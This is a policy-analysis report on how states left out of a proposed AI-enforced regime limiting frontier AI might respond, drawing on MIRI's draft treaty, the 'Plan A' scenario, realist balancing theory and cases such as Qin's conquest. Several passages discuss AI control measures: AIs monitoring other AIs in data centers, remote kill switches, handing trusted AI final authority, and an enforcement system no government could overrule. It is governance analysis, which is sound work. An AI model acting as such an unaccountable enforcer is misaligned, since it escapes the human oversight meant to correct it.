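# Would Excluded States Balance Against an AI-Enforced International Regime?

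## What is an AI-enforced regime, and which states would be outside it?

An AI-enforced regime is an international arrangement that limits the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) and uses advanced AI to detect and stop violators, including states that never joined. No such regime exists, but researchers have published designs that come close, mostly because they fear that a company or government will build superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability at every cognitive task) before anyone knows how to control it. If they are right, a ban that covers only willing states would offer little protection, since a single holdout could cause a disaster for everyone. The designs therefore also cover states that have not agreed to them, and those states would have to decide how to respond.

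Political scientists distinguish three main responses to a stronger or more threatening power. A state balances when it builds up arms or forms alliances to check that power, bandwagons when it aligns with the power for safety or gain, and acquiesces when it accepts the power's dominance without joining or resisting it. A hegemon is an actor strong enough to set and enforce the main rules of the international system. A regime that could stop AI development everywhere would be close to a hegemon, at least over one technology. The proposals and the diplomacy around them are on record, but outsiders' reactions have to be inferred because nobody has tried such a regime.

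### What enforcement would involve

The nearest thing to a treaty text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains fifteen draft articles with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, governs the coalition by consensus. Either member can veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates monitoring and maintains the technical rules. Other states may join the coalition, and the Council may invite some of them to its debates, but the draft leaves further Council seats to negotiation. Ordinary members can recommend amendments, but amendments take effect once the Council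 members agree, so an ordinary member can be bound by a change it opposed.

The limits apply to everyone, including the two leaders. They are based on how much computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), goes into a training run, the process that produces an AI model. Training above 10^24 FLOP is forbidden. Between 10^22 and 10^24, inspectors from both the United States and China must be on site and approve the run in writing. The upper limit is below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a declared and monitored facility. According to the draft, 16 such chips would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded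 university lab owns.

Enforcement against a state outside the coalition begins with restricting its supply of AI chips and the machines that make them. Members may not sell it either one unless the Technical Body authorizes the sale, and requests are denied by default. According to the commentary, outsiders could still rent monitored chips through the cloud, though the coalition could block this too.

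For detection, members use satellites, intercepted signals, cyber espionage and supply-chain records, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. They can also request short-notice "challenge inspections", but these need the Council's consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own soil. Non-members have not agreed to give anyone access, so finding out what they do would depend largely on espionage. The draft encourages but does not require members to help with this.

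If a state is found to be working toward superintelligence, the response normally starts with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, states may take what Scher and colleagues call Protective Actions: cyber sabotage of AI projects, seizure of chip clusters, and military attacks that disable or destroy AI hardware. In an emergency, they may skip the earlier steps. A state that takes Protective Actions must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex territory or pursue regime change.

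Under this article, any single member may take a Protective Action, and the Council reviews it afterwards. The draft also presumes that unauthorized development above the training limits aims at superintelligence, so a non-member that repeated DeepSeek's training run could qualify as a target even if it wanted the model for its hospitals or its army. Members promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, but non-members have made no such promise. The article makes no exception for a target with nuclear weapons.

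The agreement is designed to be hard to leave. A member may withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, wording the drafters took from existing arms-control treaties, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must place its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under Council-approved control or make them permanently inoperable. After withdrawing, it can still be subject to Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues concede that these terms go further than any they could readily find in past treaties, and they cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and accepted sanctions in order to have nuclear weapons. Their commentary also mentions harsher options, including kill switches inside each great power's data centers that the other could trigger.

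As written, the draft has states enforce limits on AI. Its articles on training, chips, inspections and protective action give AI no part in enforcement. Intelligence agencies look for hidden chips, inspectors visit sites, governments decide and armed forces strike. The closest the draft comes to automatic enforcement is a provision for remote switches on the chips, and the Council would decide when to use them. Since the draft allows people to go on using existing models, a coalition could well use them to sift satellite images or probe a foreign network, but this is speculation about practice, and nothing in the articles on detection or force depends on it.

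### Plan A and other designs

*AI 2040: Plan A* gives AI a larger role. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published this scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text but speaks only for himself, outlines the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move them into licensed data centers, where each side's auditors can inspect the other's sites. Together they raise a common limit on AI capability, pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human minds, and use those systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

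According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the plan, each side's new computing capacity would also have kill switches that its rival controls, or would be located in third countries where the rival could destroy it without starting a great-power war.

Alexander's outline gives AI two roles in enforcement. Inside the data centers, AIs from other companies and countries watch each system and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are trustworthy, governments hand them what the plan calls the sovereignty layer, the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while elected or party leaders continue to make policy. An AI could then refuse an unprovoked launch. This gives AI authority over the members' own weapons, but the outline does not assign it to sabotage or strike a non-member's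 data center. An AI-enforced regime in the full sense would combine MIRI's use of force against outsiders with Plan A's trusted AIs. Neither the MIRI articles nor Alexander's outline contains that combination.

The outline covers the rest of the world only briefly. Other countries would join as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who follow the rules in return for shared benefits. Alexander adds that their consent is not strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI. Rodriguez and Cox describe a broader arrangement, which would eventually include every country with a major AI program or a part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies, and all would verify one another. It is hard to say which reading would prevail. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no actual decision procedures. If so, an outside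 state could not know who would decide its case, or how.

The range of possible designs is wider than these two. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argued that only four forms are potentially viable for governing states' military sectors:

- A non-proliferation regime on the model of the NPT, which they call NPT+. A few powers keep the technology, agree on norms for its use and compensate the states to which they deny it.
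- Intrusive monitoring of AI development in all nations, with either states or an international body enforcing the limits.
- An international monopoly, in which a single actor or organization controls the cutting edge by deliberate agreement.
- De facto hegemony, in which one actor gets so far ahead, or locks in a temporary advantage so firmly, that it controls the technology without any agreement.

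The MIRI draft denies technology to outsiders, as the NPT does, but it also caps what the leading powers may do, so it belongs mainly to the monitoring family. This hurts its prospects, because Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. They rate NPT+ as easier to set up, partly because it doesn't need the consent of the states it affects, as American controls on chip exports have shown. But it would divide the world into "haves" and "have-nots". An international monopoly would need less invasive monitoring but might erode national sovereignty. De facto hegemony would not need other states' consent. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the United States might have tried it during its brief nuclear monopoly, and they see no reason to expect the same restraint from whoever first builds transformative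 AI.

### Who would be outside

Which states are outside the regime depends first on who leads it. The MIRI draft and Plan A both describe a joint regime led by the United States and China. A bloc regime would include one great power and its allies and exclude a rival great power. *2028 AI leadership*, by the American AI company Anthropic, reflects the thinking behind a bloc regime. It argues that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment" and that the United States should stop helping China to catch up. It argues for staying ahead and shaping the rules, but stops well short of calling for the disabling of foreign data centers, which is the kind of enforcement a bloc regime would add.

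A joint regime would include China, the only state that could come close to matching the United States in AI. Under a US-led bloc regime, China would be an opponent with nuclear weapons and its own chip industry. A joint regime could also quickly become a bloc regime if one of its founders left.

In this report, an excluded state is one that is subject to the regime's enforcement but has no real share in its decisions. There are four kinds, which need to be analyzed separately. The examples in the table illustrate each kind and are not forecasts of which states would stay out.

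| Kind of excluded state | Example | What it holds | Its position under the MIRI terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed great power | Russia outside a joint regime; China outside an American-led bloc | Nuclear forces and a veto in the Security Council | Members deny it chips; it can block the appeal to the Council but not the steps after it |
| Middle power with chips or a chip industry | The Netherlands or South Korea, if either refused to join | Data centers, researchers, or a bottleneck in chip production | Unauthorized training above the limits could make its data centers targets |
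| Small state with neither | Most members of the United Nations | Territory, energy, a vote in the General Assembly | It cannot buy AI chips from members without special permission |
| Member that leaves | Any signatory | Trained staff and knowledge of how inspections work | It gives up its large clusters and stays open to Protective Actions |

The drafters are most cautious about the great powers. Scher and colleagues accept that the permanent members of the Security Council, and other states with large economic and military resources, will join only if membership serves their security and economic interests. Elsewhere they expect that a coalition containing both the United States and China could attract nearly all other states. That expectation may be sound for small countries, but it is a guess for Russia. It would not apply to a regime run by an American-led bloc, because China would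 be outside the coalition.

Middle powers look less weak together than they do individually. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) calls them "AI bridge powers" and argues that they could produce frontier models within the next few years if they pooled their computing power and talent, though keeping up with the frontier would probably take much more investment. The estimate includes capacity that is only planned or within reach, and a regime that controlled chip sales could block much of that. Some middle powers would also have leverage over the chip supply. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. Because of Taiwan's disputed status, the drafters propose that it follow the agreement without signing, much as it already accepts nuclear inspections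 without being a party to the NPT.

It also matters how a state came to be outside. A state is shut out if the regime offers it no membership, or only membership that would require it to give up its security. It refuses if it turns down an offer it could have accepted without doing so. The MIRI draft aims at global participation, so most states outside it would formally be refusers, whereas a bloc regime built to keep a rival behind would shut that rival out. Threats and inducements could still persuade a refuser to join, but a state that has been shut out cannot make itself safe by joining. The distinction is less clear when the only offer is membership without a vote, because a government that turns this down has legally refused but may reasonably feel that it was offered nothing.

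### How far diplomacy has got

Real negotiations are nowhere near creating an AI-enforced regime. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman quoted in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At their Washington summit in late September they agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and China's foreign ministry said the next round of talks would take place in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have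 to disclose, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes.

As of the start of December 2026, the latest public statement appears to be from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted on November 11 in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said that the dialogue had been established and the incident channel was still being set up, and that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. His quoted remarks do not make clear whether the November round had taken place.

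Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI accidents, but no comprehensive governance for now. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be near the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

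MIRI has sketched a staged path to its agreement, and the second stage includes secure channels between officials and advance notice of major training runs. The terms reported from September and November do not include advance notice, a cap on training, chip inspections or joint measures against third countries. Other states currently face American export controls and the lead of the two front-runners, but these fall far short of a regime that could shut down a data center abroad.

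## What do theories of balancing and bandwagoning predict?

Most theories of how states choose sides come from realism, the school of international relations that starts from the premise that no world government can protect states from one another. Realists disagree about whether outsiders react to power, to threat or to the chance of gain. They developed their theories for states with armies and borders. In *The Past, Present, and Future of Realism* (2024), an interview in Fletcher Security Review, Stephen Walt, a leading realist, named artificial intelligence as something the field still has to theorize. Applying these theories to an AI-enforced regime therefore means drawing inferences from their premises.

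### Balancing against power

Kenneth Waltz (1988), in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, assumes that states want at least to survive and that they live in anarchy, meaning that no central authority holds a monopoly of legitimate force. Each state must therefore look after its own security. But what makes one state safer usually makes others less safe, even if that state arms only for defense. The others respond, and the first state takes their response as proof that it was right to worry. A state may invite attack if it has too little power, and may drive others to arm and combine against it if it has too much. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, quotes an earlier book in which Waltz writes that secondary states with a free choice go to the weaker side, because the stronger side is the one that threatens them.

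Waltz's argument leaves out a strong state's good intentions because nobody can hold the state to them later. If his premises hold, an excluded state should give little weight to the MIRI draft's ban on annexation and regime change, since no court could make the United States and China respect it.

The prediction for a bloc regime is that China, shut out, would build up its own chips, AI and armed forces, and that Russia would lean toward China as the weaker side. This would probably happen early. Waltz argues that when two great powers compete, both know who threatens whom, each readily sees the other's gain as its own loss, and both respond promptly.

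In a two-power world, Waltz expects the two great powers to resist each other themselves, because their allies are too weak to do it for them. A joint regime would put both powers on the same side. Other states would still want to check it, and in a line that Schweller quotes, Waltz explicitly includes power amassed by a "coalition of states" in what states try to check. But no remaining state would be strong enough to do so alone. The same reasoning suggests that the coalition would not last. Each founder would still be the most dangerous state in the world to the other, so each should watch its partner more closely than it watches any outsider. A joint regime would then be more likely to split than to lose to a counter-alliance, and an outsider might do best to wait for the split.

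Ordinary members would do little to restrain the founders. Waltz observes that the leader of an unequal alliance need not worry much about its followers, who usually have little choice but to stay. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States opposed its two main allies, Britain and France, and put heavy financial pressure on Britain, without endangering itself or the alliance.

Waltz insists that his theory describes the pressures on all states in a given position and does not explain the foreign policy of any one of them. Christensen and Snyder, in *Chain gangs and passed bucks*, see a tension between such a theory and how other scholars use it. We can use the theory to predict that Russia would feel pressure to balance, but not that Russia would do so by a certain year. The theory's premise of anarchy would also weaken as the regime succeeded. A coalition able to stop forbidden work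 everywhere would have a near-monopoly of force over one technology, which would end anarchy in that field. The theory therefore applies best while the founders are still building the regime.

### Balancing against threat

During the Cold War, the United States was the strongest state, so by this logic the others should have combined to contain it. Instead it had rich and powerful allies such as Britain, France, West Germany and Japan, while the weaker Soviet Union had mostly poor ones. Walt (1987) concluded in *The Origins of Alliances* that states balance against threats, not power alone, and that they balance far more often than they bandwagon. How threatening a state is depends on its aggregate power, its proximity, its offensive capability and what others believe about its intentions. The Soviet Union seemed more threatening because it was closer to Western Europe and Japan, had an army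 designed for conquest and professed an aggressive ideology. In the Fletcher Security Review interview, Walt adds that Finland and Sweden recently gave up neutrality to join NATO because Russia had come to look more dangerous, even though it is weaker than the Soviet Union was.

As Schweller summarizes the theory, states are most likely to balance when they are strong enough to affect the outcome, can find allies and do not yet know who will win. If any of these conditions is missing, bandwagoning becomes somewhat more likely. Most small states are too weak to affect the outcome, and against a joint regime they would also struggle to find an ally strong enough to do so.

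A joint regime would have far more aggregate power than any other group of states, since it would combine the two leading AI powers and the two largest economies. A bloc regime would have less, and it would leave out a great power that other states could rally to. Governments might disagree about how strong either regime was. Defense Priorities (2024), an American think tank that favors a restrained foreign policy, points out that no single measure of power works for every state. One index it cites combines military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, and urban and total population. It doesn't include chips or AI, so a regime could become much stronger without moving up the index.

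Distant states normally seem less threatening than nearby ones. Defense Priorities' *The balance of power* explains that the ability to project power falls with distance. Distance would still limit a regime that enforced its rules with bombs, because aircraft need bases, fuel and routes. Cyber sabotage weakens this protection, because the attacker needs a way into the target's network, which may be no harder to find from another continent than from across the border. Some protection remains, because a government could cut its clusters off from outside networks and force the attacker to rely on human agents, tampered hardware or missiles.

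Proximity helps determine who balances, because neighbors have the most to fear and so the best reason to act first. A regime that could reach every state equally well could make alliances against it more or less likely. It would alarm more governments, but none would have a neighbor's reason to take the lead. Geography would also matter, because a joint regime would include China, which borders Russia and India, and a bloc regime would probably include American allies next to both China and Russia.

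AI enforcement scores highest on offensive capability. To stop training runs on foreign soil, a regime has to know where other states keep their computers, get into their networks or buildings, and disable the hardware before the run ends. AI that searched intelligence for hidden sites and broke into networks would make this faster and cheaper. Much the same capabilities would also work against air defenses, power grids or nuclear command systems. Refusing to sell chips is far less threatening, because it leaves the target with everything it already has. Remote switches fall in between, since they can disable the chips that carry them but not much else. A regime that relied on chip controls would therefore look much less offensive than one that relied on AI-run sabotage, even if both enforced the same limits.

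Governments can count chips and measure distances, but they have to guess at intentions, and most of the argument would be about those. The founders of a joint regime could point to the limits on their own AI programs and to the MIRI draft's restraints on the use of force. A skeptic could answer that the two governments can rewrite the rules and would keep their armies and existing AI models. A bloc regime would have a weaker case because, if it followed Anthropic's paper, its declared purpose would include keeping China behind, which would leave Beijing little doubt about its intentions.

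Doubt about intentions can delay balancing for years. One critic objected that the democracies were slow to balance against Nazi Germany, which should have been an easy case for the theory. According to Schweller, Walt replied that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous until the Munich agreement of 1938 and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939. Outsiders might likewise tolerate a joint regime while it only withheld chips, then turn against it together after its first strike on a data center whose owner denied any interest in superintelligence. If so, a lack of opposition in the first few years would be weak evidence of how they would behave later.

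### Joining the stronger side for gain

Schweller objects that Walt looked only at states under threat, and so could find only resistance and surrender. Walt's comparison left out states that join the stronger side for gain, without being threatened. In Schweller's view, states balance to avoid losses and bandwagon to make gains, and bandwagoning is more common than either Waltz or Walt allows because it usually requires little sacrifice.

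His theory starts from what each state wants. Let *x* be the cost a state will bear to gain what it covets, and *y* the cost it will bear to defend what it has. Its interest is *x* − *y*. A negative result means that the state is satisfied with the existing order, and a positive one means that it is revisionist, or wants to change it. Schweller sorts states into four animals along this line:

- Lions will pay a high price to keep what they have but little to get more. They balance, or leave the job to others if they can.
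- Lambs will pay little for either purpose. They appease the strong, follow the apparent winner or keep their distance in the hope that the predator will eat them last.
- Jackals have limited ambitions and follow a stronger aggressor for a share of the spoils.
- Wolves have unlimited ambitions and will take great risks to achieve them.

After the subtraction, a state that would sacrifice a great deal both to make gains and to defend what it has gets the same score as one that would sacrifice nothing for either. A government can hardly treat the two alike. Russia could be a state of the first kind.

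Schweller gives many examples of states that bandwagoned for reward. In 1805 Bavaria promised Napoleon 20,000 troops in return for his help in increasing its power. The case closest to an AI regime is Turkey in 1945. The Allies had decided that only countries that had entered the war against the Axis by March 1 could attend the founding conference of the United Nations. Turkey preferred to stay neutral but declared war on February 23. The founders of an AI regime could set a similar deadline and let only early members help write the rules.

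Whether dissatisfied states would join depends on what they are dissatisfied with. A joint regime would freeze the ranking in AI with the United States and China at the top. Schweller expects satisfied states to join a coalition that protects the existing order even when that coalition is the stronger side, so countries content with their place would probably sign. A country that resented the ranking would need something that improved its position, such as a Council seat or a large share of the computing power. Under a bloc regime, it might instead join China for gain if it believed China was the rising power, and bandwagoning would then strengthen the excluded side.

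Weak governments may align with a great power for domestic reasons. Schweller describes Deborah Larson's argument that such alignment can help a shaky regime end foreign subversion, weaken its domestic rivals and obtain economic aid. Walt, however, finds in *The Origins of Alliances* that foreign aid is not by itself a powerful cause of alignment.

According to Schweller, a state that joins an alliance under duress makes a poor ally because it looks for revenge and leaves at its first chance. He thinks the coalition that finally beat Napoleon would never have formed if Napoleon had not attacked his own allies and neutral countries. An AI-enforced regime that used force against states willing to cooperate could turn them against it in the same way.

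### Can a regime be a rival power?

All of these theories treat states as the units that matter. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) gives the usual definition of a pole, or top-rank power, as a state that has an especially large share of the world's capabilities and excels in every component of capability: population and territory, resources, economy, armed forces and organization. An international AI authority would have no population or territory, so it could not be a pole however good its AI was.

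This matters less than it seems to, as long as the authority gets its power from its members. In the Fletcher Security Review interview, Walt says major powers write and enforce the rules of international institutions, which always reflect the underlying balance of power. A realist in Moscow would focus on the governments that own the weapons rather than on the authority's staff.

The threat a coalition poses to outsiders depends on how it makes decisions as well as on its members' combined power. If it can act only by consensus, its most cautious member can block action, so outsiders have less to fear than the coalition's combined power suggests. But the MIRI draft lets any single member take a Protective Action, so outsiders would have to worry about the least restrained member.

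The theories fit worst if an AI system ran enforcement and no government could overrule it. Waltz assumes that actors want to survive, but an enforcement system might not. Under Walt's theory, states would have to judge the system's intentions, which is a technical question about its behavior that even its builders might be unable to answer with confidence. Governments could fear such a system, but the theories don't predict when they would.

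Supporters could argue that a regime with a narrow mandate is not a rival power. It would claim no land, collect no taxes, and require obedience only on AI. It would also limit its own founders, and a country with no wish to train frontier models could carry on much as before. Ikenberry and colleagues distinguish material power from influence, and by that standard a regime could have great influence over one technology without dominating world politics. The Cold War also supports the argument. The strongest state attracted allies because it seemed less dangerous to them than its rival did.

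However, a government deciding whether to arm has to judge what the regime could do, whatever its charter allows. The founders could widen the mandate by agreement between two governments. Software that finds hidden data centers might also help find hidden missiles. Hospitals, factories and armies all use AI, so whoever decides who may train it has influence over much of what a state does.

This reply is most convincing for nuclear powers. American and Chinese forces could already do small states great harm, so a regime would add little to what those states have to fear. Russia, or China under a bloc regime, relies on nuclear weapons to deter such force. A tool that could find its missiles or get into its command systems would threaten that protection. Technical limits should reassure these states more than legal limits, because a chip's off switch cannot be used to hunt submarines, whatever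 its owner intends.

### The regime as an alliance against superintelligence

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) presents the proposed agreement as a defensive coalition against superintelligence. It cites rivals who joined forces against a greater danger. Athens and Sparta fought together against Persia, the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan, and Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with Stalin as soon as Germany invaded the Soviet Union. MIRI argues that if superintelligence is at least as serious a threat as the Nazis were, the United States and China have the same reason to put their rivalry aside.

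If MIRI is right about superintelligence, it would score very high on Walt's factors. Its capabilities would be enormous, distance would offer no protection, and nobody could be sure of its goals. A government that joined the regime because it believed this would be balancing against superintelligence, even though it sided with the two strongest states in the world, while one that joined out of fear of Washington would be bandwagoning. Both would have signed the same treaty, so any test of the theories would need evidence of why governments joined.

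One weakness of the analogy is that the Greeks could see the Persian army, while superintelligence does not exist yet and a coalition can prevent it only by acting against the people and governments that might build it. MIRI's essay describes a plausible world in which either the United States or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. Other states and companies range from supportive to openly hostile, and the prospect of unlimited wealth and power tempts some of the hostile ones. MIRI believes that a coalition could not deter all of these actors and would have to defeat their efforts. It concedes that critics could reasonably say the threat is not clear, external or defeatable, but expects the threat to become clearer with time.

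A government that does not share this fear would see the world's strongest powers preparing to act against it over a danger it considers imaginary. Governments can also fail to recognize a real danger. In 1940 the British ambassador Stafford Cripps tried to persuade Stalin that German expansion threatened both their countries. According to Schweller, Stalin answered that he saw no danger of Germany engulfing Europe and did not want the old balance of power back. He joined the coalition only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. If MIRI is right, governments could not safely wait for equally clear proof that superintelligence is dangerous, because the catastrophe itself might be the first such proof.

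Agreement about the danger would not guarantee that outsiders accept the regime either. In the Fletcher Security Review interview, Walt says of climate change that states with compelling reasons to cooperate may still disagree on how serious the problem is, what to do about it and who should pay. An outsider might accept that superintelligence is dangerous but trust its own scientists to control it, or it might want a halt but refuse to let Washington and Beijing run one. Inspection rights and a vote could win over a government that only distrusted the founders, but they would do little to persuade one that thought the danger was invented. A government that feared superintelligence more than it feared the founders might accept the regime despite its doubts. This would resemble what Steven David, whom Schweller also discusses, calls omnibalancing, in which leaders appease a lesser adversary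 to deal with a greater one.

MIRI also accepts that coalitions last only as long as the threat does. An outsider that expected the founders to fall out once the danger seemed to fade would have a reason to wait instead of signing. It would also want to know what the founders planned to do afterwards. The essay cites Bretton Woods, where the Allies designed the postwar financial system while the war was still going on. The members of an AI regime would probably also plan the order after the halt before the halt ended, and states without a vote would have little say in it.

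### What would count against each theory?

A fair test of balancing theory needs a deadline, because a defender can always claim that missing alliances will form later. The table assumes that a regime has operated for ten years, an arbitrary period, and has used force at least once. "Balance of interests" is Schweller's name for his theory.

| Excluded state | Theory | Prediction | Observation that would count against it |
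|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed great power | Balance of power | It arms and seeks partners; China does so more effectively against a bloc than Russia does against a joint regime | It lets its forces and AI programs shrink while the regime grows stronger |
| Nuclear-armed great power | Balance of threat | It balances hard if enforcement tools endanger its nuclear forces, and less if the regime only withholds chips | It reacts in the same way to chip controls and to attacks on its networks |
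| Nuclear-armed great power | Balance of interests | It joins if membership improves its position, and resists if the regime freezes an order it dislikes | It turns down a large gain in status, or joins for nothing |
| Middle power with chips or a chip industry | Balance of power | It sides with the weaker great power, or pools its efforts with other middle powers if both great powers are inside | It freely joins an American-led bloc that is stronger than China |
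| Middle power with chips or a chip industry | Balance of threat | It sides against whichever great power looks more dangerous, often the nearer one | It joins the side that it considers more dangerous, although it has strong allies against that side |
| Middle power with chips or a chip industry | Balance of interests | It trades its place in the supply chain for a seat or a share of the benefits | It is dissatisfied and under no threat, yet refuses a generous offer |
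| Small state with neither | Balance of power | It prefers the weaker side but usually has to submit to the stronger | It has a safe choice and picks the stronger side |
| Small state with neither | Balance of threat | It bandwagons or acquiesces, because it lacks strength and allies | It resists openly without a strong ally |
| Small state with neither | Balance of interests | It follows the apparent winner or keeps its distance, unless it has ambitions of its own | It has no such ambitions, yet pays a high price to oppose the regime |
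| Member that leaves | Balance of power | It leaves because it fears the founders' growing power, then arms and looks for partners | It leaves, but neither arms nor looks for partners |
| Member that leaves | Balance of threat | It leaves after new weapons or a use of force make the founders look more dangerous | Members leave at the same rate whether or not the founders look more dangerous |
| Member that leaves | Balance of interests | It leaves when another power offers more, or when the pressure that made it join eases | Members that joined under pressure stay after it eases, while well-rewarded members leave |

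## How often have states balanced against a dominant power?

Political scientists developed balance-of-power theory to explain modern Europe, where no state ever conquered all the others. The theory fits the record elsewhere much less well, since in several ancient systems one state came to control most of the rest. Within Europe, the great powers often allied against a leading land power but seldom against a leading sea power. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, no military alliance of great powers formed against the United States. How this record applies to an AI-enforced regime therefore depends on which of these dominant powers the regime would resemble.

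### Balancing outside Europe

Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, argue that because scholars built balance-of-power theory from European evidence, that evidence can't confirm the theory for any other system. The volume's eight case studies of other systems cover the Middle East under the Assyrian Empire, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

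The studies test two claims. The first is that states mostly respond to a would-be hegemon by balancing against it. The second is that, as a result, hegemony is rare and two or more great powers usually share the top rank. If states regularly balanced but lost, the first claim would be true and the second false.

Kaufman and colleagues count an action as balancing only if it aims to check a state that could dominate the whole system. Besides arms and alliances, they include copying the leading state's weapons and institutions, which they call emulation. They count siding with the potential hegemon against a local rival as bandwagoning, however dangerous the rival is. Walt would call the same choice balancing if the rival were the greater threat, so some of the cases they count as failures to balance would support his theory.

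They define hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy, and treat it as a matter of degree. A ruler could keep his throne and army and still be under a hegemon, as the kings of Korea and Vietnam were under Ming China. They class a whole system as hierarchic once one state dominates most of it politically and militarily. By their definition of hegemony, an AI-enforced regime would be a narrow one, however many countries it covered.

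These cases ended in hegemony "over and over again", as Kaufman and colleagues put it, which is enough to refute the theory's claim about results. They then asked whether states had at least tried to balance and been overwhelmed, since the theory could still be right about how states behave. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a scholar's summary of his review essay on four books, similarly concludes that the evidence rules out the stronger versions of the theory, and that a weak version survives only by separating what states do from the results Waltz expected. That difference would matter to an excluded government, which might have good reason to resist the regime and still expect to lose.

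Kaufman and colleagues draw on several explanations of why resistance fails. A coalition that stops a hegemon protects every state, including those that contributed nothing, so each has a reason to leave the fighting to others. States next to the rising power may prefer mild submission to the risk of annihilation. Governments may also disagree about which power is the real danger, and weakening one potential hegemon can make it easier for another to dominate. Reform is slow because a ruler who wants a stronger army usually has to take money or privileges from powerful people at home.

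Other conditions help states balance against a dominant power. Europe's balance lasted partly because new powers, above all Russia and the United States, entered the system from its edges and opposed whichever state was rising in the center. Strong local identities make conquered people harder to rule. Kaufman and colleagues also cite the argument that nationalism and international acceptance of self-determination helped end the European colonial empires after 1945.

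### How Qin defeated its rivals one by one

The best-known failure of balancing happened in ancient China. Victoria Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) compares the Chinese states of 656 to 221 BCE with the European states of 1495 to 1815. Both systems had frequent wars, decaying feudal ties, sovereign territorial states and shifting alliances. In China, the state of Qin conquered all its rivals and founded an empire, while Europe stayed divided.

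Hui argues that an ambitious state can overcome the two forces that normally restrain a conqueror: other states combine against it, and expansion takes more resources as its armies move farther from home. The state can divide its opponents, use deceit and brutality, and carry out what she calls self-strengthening reforms, such as building a national army, collecting taxes directly and appointing officials on merit. These reforms help it supply distant campaigns, hold conquered territory and draw more soldiers and taxes from it. The state also needs fewer allies, so it has to share less of the gains.

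Chinese states did know how to form coalitions. In the fourth century BCE, Wei was the strongest state. When it attacked its neighbors Zhao and Han, the state of Qi came to their rescue both times and defeated Wei. Qin, in the far west, looked less dangerous. Around the middle of that century, its minister Shang Yang began reforms that tied rank to success in war and put more of the population under officials who answered to the ruler. Qi Haixia's *Balancing in Ancient China* says that Qin won many wars after these reforms.

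The eastern states saw the threat from Qin, and several of them attacked it together in 318 BCE but failed. Qin then tried to keep them apart by making bargains with individual states, a policy Chinese strategists called the horizontal alliance. In the most famous case, according to the traditional account, a Qin envoy promised the large southern state of Chu a great tract of land if it broke with its ally Qi. Once Chu did, the envoy offered only about a hundredth of the land. The furious king of Chu attacked Qin without his former ally and lost.

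Qin also gained when its rivals balanced against another state. By the 280s BCE, Qi had grown strong enough to alarm its neighbors, and a coalition that included Qin overran most of Qi's territory. The balancing succeeded, but it crippled one of the few states that could have led the resistance to Qin.

Qin's later strategy was to befriend distant states while attacking nearby ones. In 260 BCE it destroyed Zhao's main army and, according to the traditional account, killed hundreds of thousands of prisoners. Such brutality fits Machiavelli's advice, which Hui quotes, to injure an enemy too badly for it to take revenge. Qin's victory was still not certain. Armies from Wei and Chu saved Zhao's capital a few years later, and another coalition drove Qin back in 247 BCE. But the allies went home after each success, and Qin recovered. Between 230 and 221 BCE it conquered the six remaining states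 one after another. Qi, the farthest away, stayed out of the fighting and surrendered last.

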